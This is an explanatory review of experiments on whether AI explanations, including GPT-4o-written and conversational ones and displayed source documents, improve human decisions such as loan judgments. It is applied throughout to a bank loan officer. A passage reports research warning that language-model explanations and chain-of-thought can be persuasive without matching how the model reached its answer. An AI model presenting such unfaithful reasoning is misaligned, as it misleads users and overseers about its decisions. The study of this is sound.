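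Marusich and colleagues also told people after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy compared with the prediction alone. Each person judged only 20 cases after six practice ones, which may be too few to learn from.

The officer gets no such feedback on new loans, but in training she could judge old ones and see each outcome straight away. If she judged 20 loans to recent arrivals for whom the model had predicted default, she would see about 8 defaults. She would see about 13 if the model were as reliable for recent arrivals as for everyone else. Chance could easily shift the 8 by two or three, so she should also see the figures for all such loans. The training takes time, and it covers only applicants the bank accepted.

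### Knowing when one's own judgment is weak

An explanation can also change how much the officer trusts her own judgment. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which people decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They couldn't see the AI's prediction when they chose. Half of them were shown charts beforehand of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three worked examples.

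In one of the experiments, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance each predicted whether 30 borrowers had repaid their loans.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of their own accuracy | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Loans delegated to the AI | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy after delegation | 63.2% | 66.0% |

The charts lowered people's confidence by 6.5 points on loans that people tend to misjudge and by 3.6 points on loans they tend to judge well. They lowered confidence only when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own, and they didn't change how accurate people thought the AI was. A loan officer who learns that the AI gives great weight to something she has ignored may start to doubt her judgment of such cases.

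The 2.8-point gain in accuracy probably came mostly from better choices about which loans to delegate to the AI, although the gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Delegating another 5.6% of loans at random would have added less than one point, because people alone were right on about 56% of the loans and the AI on less than 70%.

This benefit was limited in the other experiment, with 149 German estate agents. The charts reduced their average error in apartment prices from about 335,000 euros to 184,000, but the AI alone would have been off by only 114,000 on average.

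These experiments support using model-wide charts in officers' training. They don't show that the charts help anyone recognise a wrong prediction, since participants never saw the predictions before they chose. The charts could also do harm when the model has learned a misleading pattern, because officers with good judgment might lose confidence in their own judgment.

### Explanations written by language models

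A language model can turn feature scores into sentences or answer an officer's questions about a prediction. So far, such text has made people follow predictions more often, but it hasn't clearly made their decisions more accurate.

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a school student would pass a course. All four groups saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and three also saw its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't raise reliance any further, and people took longer to respond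 to them.

GPT-4o was no longer current by the time the results came out. The researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they haven't tested the newer models' explanations on people.

Conversation can make over-reliance worse. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with predictions from an AI that was right on 70% of them. One group saw only the predictions. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals, through one of four interfaces.

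| What people used | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that discussed the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language model that took free questions | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

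The differences in accuracy between groups are not statistically significant, and no group was as accurate as the AI alone. But after wrong advice, every group with explanations switched away from a larger share of its correct answers than the prediction-only group did, and the language model group's share was larger than the dashboard group's. Each person's RSR depends on at most three decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Participants made their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice, but this was evidently not enough to prevent over-reliance.

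He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do. One supporting result is that people who used the language model were worse than users of the other three interfaces at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI. People in all four groups with explanations switched to the AI's answer in 57% or 58% of disagreements, so the language model's users seem to have followed the AI about as often as the others did, but in worse cases.

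Written explanations can also be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, warns. This applies equally to chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers haven't settled how to measure whether this text faithfully reflects the model's decision process, and part of the thesis examines whether the existing measures are reliable.

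Marusich and colleagues prompted the language model in their experiment to give its prediction before explaining it, so the written reasons could not have contributed to the prediction. A bank that uses a language model to describe SHAP scores has to check both that the scores match the predictive model and that the text matches the scores.

### Showing the evidence

A system can show people the documents behind its answer instead of describing its reasons. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people each saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each verdict, people chose whether to use it or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based the verdict on, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation.

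| Written explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source of information. Those who had a written explanation were less likely to open every document, perhaps because they found the explanation sufficient.

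In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people followed them. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, and nearly everyone opened some of them. This fits the cost-benefit account, although other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

The experiment can't show whether the documents reduced over-reliance, because every group had them. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any. The researchers withheld the names of the sources, which led some participants to judge a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

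Sun's thesis reprints this paper as a chapter. The thesis's findings on trust and evidence come from the same 208 people, so they do not independently confirm the paper's.

The bank could similarly place the relevant document next to each feature score, such as the hospital's letter beside "eight months in the job" and the bank statements beside "two late payments". The officer could then spot a wrong start date in seconds. If the file contains no employment contract, the screen could have a button to request one. These documents would help her check the facts behind the 62%, but not whether the nurse will repay. To test whether the documents improve decisions, the bank should compare the decisions of officers who have them with those of officers who see only the prediction and the scores.
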